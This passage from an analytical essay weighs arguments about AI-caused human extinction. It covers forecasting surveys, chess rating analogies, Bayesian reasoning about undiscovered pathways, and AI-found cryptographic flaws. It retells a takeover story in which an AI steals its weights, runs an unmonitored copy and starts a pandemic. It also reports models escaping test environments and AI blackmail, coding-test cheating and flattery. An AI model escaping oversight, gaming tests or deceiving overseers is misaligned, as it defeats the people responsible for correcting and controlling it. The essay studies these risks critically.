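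Samotsvety's figures also show how the method of averaging can change the ranking. For unintentional biological or chemical disasters, the individual estimates were 10%, 2% and 0.8%. For biological weapons, they were 2%, 2% and 2.5%. The group's own method puts accidents slightly ahead, at 2.6% against 2.2%, while a simple average puts them far ahead, at 4.3% against 2.2%. The medians are tied at 2%.

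People's mistakes can overlap as well. Respondents who read the same books and talk to the same colleagues may all overrate a familiar pathway, and adding more of them doesn't help much. If the errors of any two respondents have a correlation of ρ, then n respondents are worth only

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Nobody knows the true correlation for questions about extinction. But if it were just 0.1, the 75 researchers in the pathway survey would be worth about nine independent opinions, and all 2,778 people in the AI Impacts survey would be worth about ten.

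### Whether guesses are good enough

Hinton has called his own figures guesses, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire from records of past fires, but forecasters have no past superintelligences to count and no tested theory for predicting what one would do.

Grace accepts that the forecasts are rough, but replies that every policy rests on a guess about the future. A government that leaves AI unregulated is assuming that the danger is small, whether or not it states a probability. She adds that the surveys refuted a common belief that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction.

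Her reply is convincing for decisions that don't need a precise number. In the 2022 tournament, for example, superforecasters and experts disagreed about the risk by a factor of eight. But it hardly mattered which group was right when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the threats to humanity, because both gave AI the largest share.

The survey by Clarke and colleagues supports the broad claim that its respondents blamed misaligned AI for about half of the imagined catastrophes, but it can't support a ranking of the five scenarios. A difference between 10% and 12.5% isn't meaningful, even though policymakers have to choose between guarding against misuse and guarding against war.

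Questions that resolve sooner may lead to better estimates. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues asked 21 AI experts and three superforecasters which earlier events would change their minds about AI causing human extinction by 2100. The interviews produced 75 forecasting questions. Forecasters who say in advance how much an event would change their estimate of the risk can't easily dismiss the event afterwards, and other people can check whether the estimate moved as they said it would.

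## Predicting that a stronger opponent wins without predicting how

Most of the researchers and forecasters who estimated the probability of human extinction did not say how it would happen. A forecast can sometimes be sound without that detail. When a chess grandmaster plays a beginner, anyone can predict who will win, but few could predict the winning moves. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply the same reasoning to superintelligence. Whether they are right depends on how closely a conflict with AI would resemble a game of chess.

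### From Vinge's story to Deep Blue

The reasoning grew out of a problem the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge had when he wanted to write about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell sent a rejection letter that began "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge couldn't describe such a character's thoughts unless he could think them himself. In his collection *True Names and Other Dangers*, he applied the problem to real life and wrote that extrapolation would break down once people created intelligences greater than their own. In a passage quoted in Arbital's *Vinge's Law*, he wrote that a bright fellow like Mark Twain could predict television, but a dog never could.

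Arbital is an online encyclopedia for which Yudkowsky wrote many of the entries on AI. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* restates the problem using Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you could predict Deep Blue's move in every position, you could play at least as well by making those moves yourself. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue can't predict all its moves. This was true of its programmers, but they still knew that it would try to win. As they made it stronger, they could be more confident that it would win but were less able to predict its next move.

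*Vingean uncertainty* means being unsure what a smarter agent will do while being fairly sure that it will reach its goal. Vinge himself was more pessimistic about prediction, and expected the world to "pass beyond our understanding" altogether.

A commenter on Arbital's page correctly objected that a person could predict Deep Blue's every move by working through its program with pencil and paper, but this would take far too long. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person who spent one minute on each would need about 380 years to reproduce one second of its play. Some programs may allow no shortcut. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy cites Stephen Wolfram's principle of computational irreducibility, which says that nobody can predict a program's complex behavior without running it.

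But being hard to predict doesn't make an agent strong. Suppose you write down a probability for each move that Deep Blue might make, and a second machine picks its moves at random using your probabilities. You would be exactly as unsure about the second machine's next move as about Deep Blue's, but you would have a much better chance of beating the random machine. If it made a move you had thought very unlikely, you would assume it had blundered, whereas you would assume Deep Blue had found something you had missed. You can be confident that Deep Blue will win because you know how it chooses its moves, not because they are hard to guess.

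### What a rating advantage is worth

Chess ratings put numbers on this. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½.

| Rating advantage | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

Each additional 400 points in the rating gap multiplies the ratio between the two players' expected scores by ten. With an 800-point rating advantage, the stronger player should score about 99 points in 100 games.

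Predicting the moves is much harder than predicting the winner. If a spectator guesses each of the stronger player's moves correctly nine times out of ten, his chance of getting them all right in a 40-move game is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. If he guesses right only half the time, his chance falls to about one in a trillion. He can still be 99% sure that the stronger player will win, even though his prediction of the moves will almost certainly be wrong.

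Nobody can apply this formula to a superintelligence, because no AI has a record of conflicts with humanity from which to calculate a rating. Chess players earn their ratings in chess games, so a rating measures the same skill that decides the games it is used to predict. Researchers test AI systems on mathematics, programming and other tasks, and anyone who infers from those results that an AI would defeat humanity is assuming that the skills carry over. The formula shows how lopsided a contest becomes when the gap is large, but nobody can use it to work out how large the gap between an AI and humanity would be.

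### Conditions for predicting the winner

Outside chess, predicting the winner without knowing the method is reasonable only under certain conditions:

- The contest takes place in a rich domain, a setting with so many options that people cannot survey them all.
- The agent's goal is clear enough to say what would count as success.
- The agent is more capable across the whole domain, not just in part of it.
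- It has enough resources to carry out its better plans.

The entry *Rich domain* adds that in a rich domain, the known rules don't let people set firm limits on what might happen. By that standard, chess is less rich than it looks. It has far too many possible games to search, but its rules set some limits. For example, a player with only a king left can't win.

Those limits hold only for what *Logical game* calls logical chess, in which nothing exists except the board and the two players. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* points out that in a real match, a player could also drug the opponent, bribe the referee or switch the pieces when nobody was looking. Engineers met the same problem when an evolutionary algorithm that was supposed to produce a clock circuit wired its transistors into a radio instead. Radio signals in the room could reach the circuit, which its designers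 had thought of as a closed system.

In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent in a rich domain cognitively uncontainable when people can't hold all its possible strategies in their minds or make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do. A top chess program is uncontainable to a beginner within the game, but he can predict its behavior in the wider world quite well because he knows it won't reach out and knock over the board.

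The beginner is right because the program can only choose chess moves. Nobody can be as confident about AI agents that write software, use the internet and message people. The models that broke out of their test environments in the summer of 2026 did something their developers had meant to prevent.

Yudkowsky also describes a stronger form of uncontainability, in which people wouldn't recognize a winning strategy even if they saw it in advance. Someone in the 11th century who wanted to cool a house might have thought of running river water over the walls. He wouldn't have recognized a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, because he didn't know the physics that makes it work. A superintelligence that understood parts of nature better than people do could have plans of this kind. Nobody knows how many such plans exist, and the next thousand years of physics might bring fewer big surprises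 than the last thousand did.

The condition about goals makes extinction harder to predict. Everyone knows that a chess program is trying to checkmate its opponent, but Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that nobody can foresee what a superintelligence would want. Their argument doesn't depend on the exact goal if people would be in the way of almost any goal the AI might have. Even so, the comparison with chess shows only that the AI would get what it wanted. Whether that would include everyone's death is the question of motive on which Soares and Christiano disagree.

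### The argument in "We'd Lose"

Yudkowsky and Soares make their case in chapter 6 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The chapter's online page, *We'd Lose*, lists questions it answers, including how an AI stuck inside a computer could threaten anyone and whether it would need a long time to gain a decisive technological advantage.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* separates "hard calls" about the future from "easy calls", according to AI Frontiers' summary of the book (2025). The book counts a superintelligence's strategy and the technologies it would invent as hard calls. It considers the outcome of a conflict with humanity an easy one, just as anyone can predict that Stockfish, a leading chess engine, will beat every human player.

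Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, summarizes their reasons for thinking the gap in ability would be large. The switches in a computer chip flip far faster than neurons fire, so a machine might think thousands of times faster than a person. At a thousand times human speed, it would do almost three years of thinking in a day. It could also remember more, avoid some human errors of reasoning and copy itself in minutes, while a person takes about 20 years to grow up.

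To get out of the computer, an AI could pay, persuade or blackmail people. Yudkowsky and Soares mention Truth Terminal, a language model with its own account on X. It asked its followers for money to hire a server, and AI Frontiers reports that it came to hold more than $50 million in cryptocurrency. This is good evidence that people will give money to an AI, but weak evidence that they would keep helping one that was harming them.

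The book compares humanity's position to that of "a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing down the firepower of a modern military". The officers of 1825 could not have planned for aircraft or guided missiles, and courage and good horses would not have helped them much. The comparison vividly illustrates losing to unfamiliar technology, but a modern army arrives with its weapons already built, thanks to two centuries of industry. An AI that had just become superintelligent would know how to do many things but would still depend on factories and power stations that people run. It would be more like modern engineers who had to defeat the regiment starting with 1825 tools. They could probably do it eventually, unless the cavalry found them before they had built better weapons.

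In the Spanish conquests of the Americas, a few hundred soldiers with guns, steel and horses helped bring down empires of millions, though they left survivors. The Spanish also had large numbers of local allies, and smallpox and other European diseases killed a huge share of the population. Many historians consider these diseases the main reason the conquests succeeded. So the conquests show that numbers alone don't protect a society, but they don't show how much of the result was due to better technology or planning.

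Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that even an AI short of superintelligence, about as clever as a "moderately genius human", would defeat humanity because it could run as many copies that all worked together. In Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky similarly thinks people would be in serious trouble if AI systems with roughly human abilities in research and planning coordinated to overthrow humanity. Drones, robots and cyberweapons might be enough for them to win, without any unknown science.

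The danger is easier to imagine without assuming superintelligence, but then much of the comparison with Stockfish no longer applies. If the AIs are no cleverer than people, their advantage lies in numbers, speed and coordination. People can measure those advantages and try to limit them, for example by controlling how many chips are available to run copies. People would also have a better chance of guessing the AIs' plan.

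The book then tells a story about an AI called Sable, which steals its own weights, runs an unmonitored copy of itself, starts a pandemic and eventually covers the Earth with power plants. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that this is only one possibility, according to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* Zvi Mowshowitz, who largely agrees with them, notes in *Book Review* that Sable often tries several tactics at once and needs only one of them to work. If five independent attempts each had a 30% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. But attempts against the same opponent are not independent, because a failed attack alerts people, who may shut the attacker down before it can make the rest.

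According to Mowshowitz, the most doubtful steps in the story are that Sable's copies all cooperate, that Sable gets well ahead of every other AI, and that nobody works out what is happening in time to organize a response. He thinks people might well notice and still lose. He also says you can keep reducing a superintelligence's abilities and it still wins, which is true only if its original advantage was very large.

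In the story, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, which was the most famous open problem in mathematics when the book came out. People using AI proved it in November 2026, and no takeover has followed. An AI can evidently reach that level in mathematics without Sable's other abilities or its aims.

### Games with a ceiling or a handicap

In noughts and crosses, a child who has learned the basic strategy can force a draw against any opponent, even a superintelligence. If some part of a conflict with AI were that simple, people could defend it perfectly, however intelligent the AI was. Disconnecting a machine from its only source of power may be such a case.

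Yudkowsky accepts the example but warns against relying on it. A machine that could turn its circuits into a radio might reach the internet and offer a bystander $20,000 to punch the human player. Noughts and crosses would still be a draw, but the machine would no longer be limited to playing it. Anyone relying on a simple defense therefore has to show that the AI can't get around it.

A stronger player can also lose if the handicap is large enough. With a king and queen against a lone king, anyone who has learned the method can force checkmate, and even the best engine can only delay it. Smaller handicaps reduce the stronger player's chances. Suppose an engine is 800 points stronger than a grandmaster but starts without its queen, and that this lowers its effective rating by as much as 1,200 points. The engine is then effectively 400 points weaker than the grandmaster, and its expected score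 falls from 0.99 to 0.09. The same handicap would matter much less against a beginner, because the beginner would soon lose a queen too.

Humans currently have an enormous material advantage over any AI because they control the armies, the factories, the power stations and the data centers in which the AI runs. An AI that attacked now would be like a chess engine playing without its queen, and probably without its rooks.

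But an AI, unlike the engine, may be able to choose when the game starts. In AI 2027's story, the AI waits until people have built it a robot economy, and by then the handicap is gone. People also reduce the handicap on their own. Scott Alexander recalls in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* that people used to answer warnings about AI by saying nobody would be stupid enough to connect such a system to the internet. Companies now do it routinely. So although humanity's head start is a good reason to doubt that an AI would win soon, it is a weak reason to think one never could.

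### What nobody can predict

Some events are unpredictable even for an unlimited intelligence. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) works out an example in which a player wants a ball to bounce for as long as possible among three disks at the top of a frictionless pinball table. Each disk has a radius of 2 cm, and the gaps between them are 5 cm.

Because the disks are curved, two balls that hit a disk at slightly different points leave it in slightly different directions, and they move further apart on the way to the next disk. If the initial error in the ball's position is d₀, the error after N bounces is at least

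d_N = (2L ÷ R)^N × d₀ = 5^N × d₀.

Starting from an error the size of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ meters, the numbers grow as follows:

| Bounces | Error in position |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00006 mm |
| 8 | 0.04 mm |
| 10 | 1 mm |
| 12 | 2.4 cm |

After 12 bounces the error is larger than the radius of a disk, so the player can't tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. With equipment that places the ball to within a tenth of a millimeter, a player could predict about three bounces. Equipment a million times more precise would raise that only to about 12, and quantum mechanics prevents anyone from going much further.

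The weather is chaotic in the same way, and AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) puts the limit for forecasting it at about ten days. The human brain may be partly chaotic too. If so, even a perfect copy of someone's brain might stop matching the original in less than a second. In that case, an AI could not find the perfect argument by testing thousands of versions on a simulation of the person it wanted to persuade.

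This counts strongly against stories in which an AI makes a single remark that changes someone's tone of voice and so sets off a long chain of events that kills everyone. No intelligence could plan such a chain, because something chaotic would break it. An AI would have to watch what happened and adjust its plan, as people do.

Heninger notes that professional pinball players deal with chaos by catching the ball on a flipper, aiming it at a ramp that returns it to them, and avoiding the parts of the table where they can't predict its path. An AI could also prefer plans that don't depend on exact predictions. Building factories doesn't require forecasting next month's weather, and con artists deceive people without simulating their brains.

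Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman drew a more hopeful conclusion from the limits on prediction. They argued that high intelligence is most useful for short-term goals, and that over longer periods people with AI advisers could keep up with a superintelligence. As evidence, they cited Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts suggests another explanation, that the smartest people don't always become chief executives because the job also requires qualities such as charisma. It is also hard to learn much about superintelligence from differences within the human range of ability.

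Luck helps the weaker side, though. A beginner will never beat a grandmaster at chess but will sometimes beat an expert at poker over one evening. The more a conflict depended on events that neither side could predict, the further the AI's chance of winning would fall below 99%.

### Intelligence and power

In an article for the Australian Human Rights Institute, Toby Walsh puts "We'll never know" first on his list of five extinction scenarios and calls it the least probable. The argument for it is that only a superintelligence could say what a superintelligence would do, and that asking people to try is like asking the family dog to imagine thermonuclear war. Walsh finds this argument annoying because nobody can answer it. Vinge had used a dog to make nearly the same point in the argument's favor. A dog can be killed by nuclear weapons even though it can't imagine them. But Walsh is right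 to be suspicious of a claim that nobody can check, and how much our failure to foresee a method proves is a separate question.

His other, more practical objection is that stories about superintelligence confuse intelligence with power. If an AI wanted to cover the planet with paperclip factories, it would need planning permission, interest groups would take it to court, and activists would stand in front of the bulldozers. Very intelligent people often fail to get their way because they run into so many obstacles.

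Yudkowsky and Soares answer this kind of objection with a parable, which Astral Codex Ten quotes. Two million years ago, some gods compare the species they have created. The god of the hominids announces that he has nearly won, which confuses the others because his apes have no claws, armor or poison. "You can't just think your way into orbit," says the god of the redwoods. Humans later reached orbit by using their brains to acquire what their bodies lacked.

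The parable shows that intelligence can turn into power, but that this can take a long time. Humans needed most of those two million years to gain that power, and a space program needs mines, factories and thousands of workers. A faster mind would speed up only part of this. Suppose people spend eight years of a ten-year project thinking and two waiting for experiments and construction. Thinking a thousand times faster reduces the eight years to about three days, but the project still takes two years.

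Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would need fewer experiments because it would learn more from existing data and simulations, and that it would use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus agrees that these methods could save a lot of time but doubts that they would make inventions such as microscopic self-replicating factories easy, especially for an AI only moderately smarter than people.

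Planning laws would probably be less of an obstacle than Walsh suggests. They restrain builders who announce what they are doing and obey the courts. An AI could work through companies whose projects looked ordinary, and a system that had already taken control would not need permission. The delays matter most early on, while an AI still depends on people who can refuse to help, and every month of delay gives them another chance to notice what it is doing.

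People could also deliberately strengthen each obstacle that Sable overcomes in the story, as Kraus points out. AI companies could guard their models' weights better, laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap AI monitors could read everything a more powerful system writes. By the time a superintelligence appeared, there might also be billions of other capable AI agents with reasons to stop it.

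Yudkowsky and Soares expect those agents to be no help, because people wouldn't know how to keep them loyal and the agents might cooperate with each other instead. Kraus answers that imperfect alignment might be enough to keep most of them from joining the attack. If he is right, the relevant rating gap is between the attacker and humanity plus its AI systems, and it could be small enough for either side to win.

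## Weighing the failure to think of a pathway

Failing to find a convincing pathway to extinction is always some evidence that there isn't one, but it doesn't prove that the danger is imaginary. The evidence can be weak enough to make almost no difference.

### What a failed search is worth

Suppose people look for a pathway by which a superintelligence could actually kill everyone, and find none. Let d be the chance that they would have found one if one existed. The chance of finding none is then 1 − d if a pathway exists and 1 if none does.

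The likelihood ratio is how probable an observation is if a claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Here it is (1 − d) ÷ 1, or simply 1 − d. Bayes' rule, the standard way of revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies the odds by that ratio:

odds that a pathway exists after the search = odds before × (1 − d)

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. Someone who starts at even odds (1 to 1) and sets d at 0.1 ends up at 0.9 to 1, which is a probability of 0.9 ÷ 1.9, or 47%. With d at 0.9, the odds fall to 0.1 to 1, or 9%. Other starting points give:

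| d | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 47% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 33% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 9% | 47% |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 1% | 8% |

One should expect a low d when the searchers are much less capable than the adversary. A beginner who can't see how a grandmaster could attack in a chess position has learned very little about whether an attack exists, but would learn a lot if a grandmaster studied the position for an hour and found no attack.

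A failed search is never evidence of danger, however low d is, because 1 − d can't be more than one. If finding a workable pathway would have raised your estimate, finding none has to lower it, at least slightly. So it's a mistake to argue that a threat nobody can describe must be especially alien and therefore especially dangerous.

The formula assumes that people never announce a pathway that wouldn't work. If they would announce one with probability f when no pathway exists, the ratio becomes (1 − d) ÷ (1 − f). With d at 0.5 and f at 0.2, the ratio is 0.625 instead of 0.5, so the failed search is somewhat weaker evidence that no pathway exists. It would be evidence that a pathway does exist only if people were more likely to announce one when there wasn't one than when there was.

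The search may not have failed. The RAND team found that manufactured gases could make the whole planet unlivable, but it did not find how an AI would get them made. Anyone who finds the ending of AI 2027 workable thinks the search has already succeeded. The calculation is for people who find none of the proposed pathways convincing.

A failed search is also better evidence against many pathways than against one. Suppose people have a 5% chance of spotting any given pathway. If only one exists, d is 5%. If ten exist and the chances are independent, d is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, and with fifty it is 92%. So the failure is a good reason to doubt that there are many pathways people could easily have noticed. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that there is a single one, which is all a superintelligence would need. And if all fifty depended on the same undiscovered science, people would probably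 miss them all.

### Reasons people could miss one

Nobody in the 11th century could have thought of an air conditioner. Similarly, d is close to zero for pathways that depend on undiscovered science. It should be much higher for pathways that use disease or drones, because many specialists understand both.

A search that finds nothing is poor evidence that there is nothing to find if it was short or half-hearted. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how a researcher asked an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, for a better way to attack the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used cipher. At first the model would not engage with the problem, reporting that there was "nothing easy to find" in the most-studied cipher of its kind. The researcher replied that models tend to think the problem is impossible and so don't try. With a handful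 of further prompts, the model kept working for days and eventually improved on the best published attack against a weakened version of AES.

People who are sure that no pathway exists may give up the search just as early, while those who are sure that one exists may accept a flawed account of it.

Anyone who finds a workable way to kill everyone has a strong reason not to publish it. If researchers had a 60% chance of finding a pathway that exists and would publish half of what they found, d would be 0.6 for them but only 0.3 for people who rely on published work. If both groups started with a 50% probability that a pathway exists, finding none would lower it to 29% for the researchers and 41% for the public. The lack of a published pathway is therefore less reassuring than it would be if researchers published everything they found, though this doesn't mean that anyone is hiding one.

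### HAWK and the ciphers that held

Cryptography is a good field for seeing how often experts miss something, because they spend years attacking one another's designs and have a strong incentive to announce a success. In 2022 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited designs for digital signatures that would stay secure even against quantum computers. Digital signatures let a computer check that a message or website is authentic. One entry, HAWK, came from an international team that included researchers at a Dutch university and a national research center, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

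HAWK survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Claude Mythos Preview then found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys, using about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 worth of computing. The Anthropic researcher who supervised the work had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly advised on organizing the project.

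People could have understood the weakness. Earlier work had proved that a certain kind of hidden structure would make an attack possible, but had left open whether anyone could find that structure in HAWK. Even the AI nearly missed it, as one of two copies of the model exploring the same idea dismissed it as infeasible before the other made it work. So the experts failed to find something they could have recognized, which is a milder failure than being shown a solution and not recognizing it.

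Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the weakness in June and the public on July 28. For several weeks, anyone who relied on published research would have wrongly thought that the search for a serious weakness had failed.

Other schemes have held up better. The improved attack on AES is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones, but it works only on a version with seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling, and is completely impractical even there. The full cipher, a US standard since 2001, remains unbroken. The model also found practical attacks on shortened versions of two other ciphers and improved attacks on three more algorithms less than tenfold. The weakness in HAWK doesn't affect NIST's other candidates. A cryptographer's blog post, *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), calls the HAWK and AES results "just very different in quality".

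HAWK shows that expert review can miss a serious weakness, but one case doesn't show that d is low. Suppose that before July someone had put the chance of a serious flaw in HAWK at 20% and thought two years of review had an 80% chance of catching it. When the review found no such flaw, the estimate would have dropped to about 5%. A 5% event can happen, and cryptographers hear much more about broken schemes than about schemes that an AI attacked without success. Human reviewers have also caught many flaws. In an earlier NIST competition they showed that several candidates were insecure, including SIKE, which they broke late in the process with an attack that took an hour on a laptop.

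AES may have no weakness for even a more intelligent attacker to use, and there may likewise be no undiscovered pathway to human extinction. But researchers have spent a quarter of a century attacking AES and publishing their results, and no list of extinction pathways has had comparable scrutiny.

There are two more reasons to be cautious about applying these cryptography results to extinction. A researcher can test an attack on HAWK by running it, but nobody can test a pathway to extinction, so people might reject a workable one without realizing it. Even in cryptography, two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in the AES attack, which the model had discovered in a week. The second reason favors the skeptics, because an AI can do cryptography by reasoning and computing alone, while a pathway that involved new diseases or machines would need experiments.

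The psychologist Steven Pinker bases a general objection on this. In a passage quoted in Scott Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), he argues that any intelligence is limited by what it can learn from observation and experiment. If so, a superintelligence would have less of an advantage over human searchers than HAWK suggests, and d would be higher. Alexander answers that each generation of models has been more intelligent than the last and that there is no good reason to expect progress to stop just before human level. His answer is convincing about intelligence, but it doesn't show that a more intelligent system could do without experiments.

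AI systems could also raise d by helping with the search. Anthropic says that in one year, language models went from failing at the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed, so a failed search with 2025's models is much weaker evidence against a pathway than a failed search with today's. But an AI search would be reassuring only if the model really tried and reported honestly. If the search did find a pathway, publishing it would be extremely dangerous.

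### Theories nobody had thought of

Philosophers of science have a version of this problem. Evidence often fits more than one explanation. *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of children who play violent video games and are aggressive in the playground. The games might cause the aggression, but bullying or parental neglect might cause both. These alternatives are easy to list, but the philosopher Kyle Stanford worries about alternatives nobody has thought of.

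Stanford argues from the history of science. Scientists have repeatedly accepted the best theory they had when the available evidence equally supported another theory that nobody had yet conceived of. For example, physicists before Einstein had excellent evidence for Newton's account of gravity, but nearly all of it also fits Einstein's. Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, discusses Stanford's description of this predicament as "recurrent" and "transient". It is transient because new ideas and evidence eventually settle each case, and recurrent because it happens again with the next theory. Stanford concludes that today's theories probably also have serious rivals that nobody has imagined.

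P. D. Magnus at first argued, in *What's new about the new induction?* (2006), that Stanford's appeal to history merely restates problems philosophers already knew about. He later defended the appeal against another philosopher, Anjan Chakravartty, who had suggested that it was a red herring. In *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation* (2009), Magnus replied that it reveals "something deep and important about science".

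Other philosophers think that a failed search can justify confidence. *The No Alternatives Argument* (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2014) shows that if many clever scientists have looked for an alternative to a theory without success, we should expect fewer alternatives to exist, and so should have more confidence in the theory. The paper's example is string theory, an attempt at a unified account of physics, which scientists defend partly in this way. The calculation with d uses the same reasoning.

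But a search may also fail because the problem was too hard for the people working on it. The original proof assumed that the number of alternatives is unrelated to how complex the problem is. *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014) shows that the result can hold without that assumption and explores the argument's limits.

A failed search makes both explanations more likely, as an example shows. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a pathway exists and a 50% chance that people are good at finding pathways. If they are good, d is 0.9, and if they are hopeless, d is zero. After a failed search, the chance that a pathway exists falls to 35%, and the chance that people are hopeless at finding one rises to 65%. A failed search should therefore make everyone somewhat less worried about the pathway and somewhat less trusting of the searchers.

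van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument*, objects that the proof begs the question, because it can't convince anyone who doesn't already accept that theories can gain support without new observations. The calculation about AI has a similar weakness. People can use it to work out what follows from their own values for d and the starting odds, but it can't persuade someone else who rejects those values.

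History supports a low d for pathways that depend on new science, but it doesn't show that such pathways exist. Many scientific revolutions produced no new weapons. Einstein's theory replaced Newton's without changing how engineers build bridges, and much of what people know about farming or disease has lasted for generations. Stanford's examples also come from theories that were replaced, while theories that have survived every challenge get less attention. The philosopher Finnur Dellsén defends limited confidence in scientific theories by asking when absence of evidence is evidence of absence. For AI, the answer depends on who has searched for pathways, for how long and with what knowledge.

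### The charge that nobody could prove it wrong

In an article for the Australian Human Rights Institute, Toby Walsh calls the appeal to unimaginable methods a "catch-22" and complains that nobody can answer it.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the most thorough version of this complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, published on the website of their company, Mechanize. They are criticizing the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand evidence from an existing superintelligence, but they want a theory that makes testable predictions about the AI systems people already have. If it makes predictions only about future superintelligences, they call it "functionally unfalsifiable".

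Barnett and colleagues also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of fitting their theory to the facts afterwards. The book's online material lists blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and flattery by AI models as signs of alien motives. Barnett and colleagues reply that humans do all of these things. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not predict how easy it would be to make capable language models friendly, and then said their theory had been compatible with this all along.

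Most of this concerns what AI systems want, while the existence of a pathway depends on what they could do. One example could prove that a workable pathway exists, but no finite search could refute the claim. The same is true of the claim that the AES cipher has a serious flaw. Cryptographers still treat that claim as meaningful. They search for flaws and become more confident in the cipher as good searches fail.

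The objection succeeds against anyone who insists that no failed search could ever count as evidence, but not against someone who says d is low and accepts that better searches should lower the estimate further. The first position sets d at exactly zero for every possible search, even one by thousands of experts using the best AI systems.

The claim that people miss things a more capable system would find can also be tested directly. If Claude Mythos Preview had examined many schemes and found only what experts already knew, the claim would have been weakened. Its result on HAWK supports the claim, although this is only one case in one field.

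Barnett and colleagues suggest another source of evidence: a long period in which they expect AI to be able to resist human control in some circumstances but not to defeat humanity. They compare an AI at that stage to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which can't take over the world. People could observe problems during that period and correct them. If AIs attempted parts of a pathway and failed, people would learn what to look for and d would rise, but an AI that waited until it was sure of winning would provide no such evidence.

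Barnett and colleagues wrote before models broke out of their test environments in the summer of 2026. Those incidents weaken the claim that AI systems reliably become more controllable with each version, though none was an attempt to kill anyone. The theory's defenders should also have to say in advance that they expect incidents of this sort.

### Cookies and starting probabilities

If the possibility of AI finding a way we can't foresee were reason enough to fear it, the same reasoning would justify fearing almost anything. Barnett and colleagues illustrate this with a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. Sharing food is consistent with many motives, including generosity and a plan to poison everyone, but nobody should take the poisoning possibility seriously without specific evidence for it.

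The calculation supports their objection. If the chance that the cookies contain poison starts at one in a billion, a useless search for poison leaves it at one in a billion. A low d preserves the prior probability but cannot raise it. So the objection holds against anyone who treats the lack of a known method as a reason for fear.

It doesn't defeat the more careful argument, which requires a separate reason to think that the adversary is far more capable than the searchers and might want something that would kill them. Nobody has such a reason about a toaster. The cookie example also differs from the debate about pathways because everybody knows that poison works, so the only doubt is about the coworker's motive. People have long experience of coworkers but none of superintelligences, which makes it harder to call a hostile superintelligence implausible but doesn't make one likely.

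The objection that the argument supplies no starting probability is correct. With d at 0.1, someone who started at 90% ends at 89%, and someone who started at 1% ends at 0.9%, so two people can agree on everything about the search and still disagree almost as much as before.

Base rates, the frequencies of similar events in the past, are the usual place to find a starting probability. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, written when GPT-4 was new, Alexander shows why they don't help much here. People have made perhaps a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture, and none of them killed everyone, which suggests a rate of about 0%. But there have also been about a dozen occasions on which one human-like species gave rise to a more intelligent one, and by his account the successor wiped out its predecessor every time, which suggests about 100%. Choosing between the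 two comparisons is as hard as the original question. (The second is also shakier than he makes it sound, since an earlier species may have died out for other reasons or evolved into the later one.)

Alexander says that a person who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it 50%, and that anyone who prefers another number has to argue for it. But the result depends on how one divides the possibilities. If "a pathway exists" and "no pathway exists" are equally likely, the chance that a pathway exists is 50%. If the possibilities are instead "one exists that uses disease", "one exists, but only with other known means", "one exists, but only with unknown means" and "none exists", and each is equally likely, the chance is 75%. A person who is totally uncertain has no reason to prefer either list. Alexander's own estimate at the time, a 33% chance that AI would cause human extinction,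 came from thinking about the subject at length.

Some decisions need only a rough starting point. The philosopher Richard Chappell argues in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* that AI deserves urgent research and precautions if there is even a 1% chance that, within a decade, people will develop technology they can't be confident of surviving. A reader commented in January 2026 that 1% was already too high. The reader argued that superintelligence could arrive in any of a great many decades, so the chance for each must be tiny, and that there was little evidence of progress towards it.

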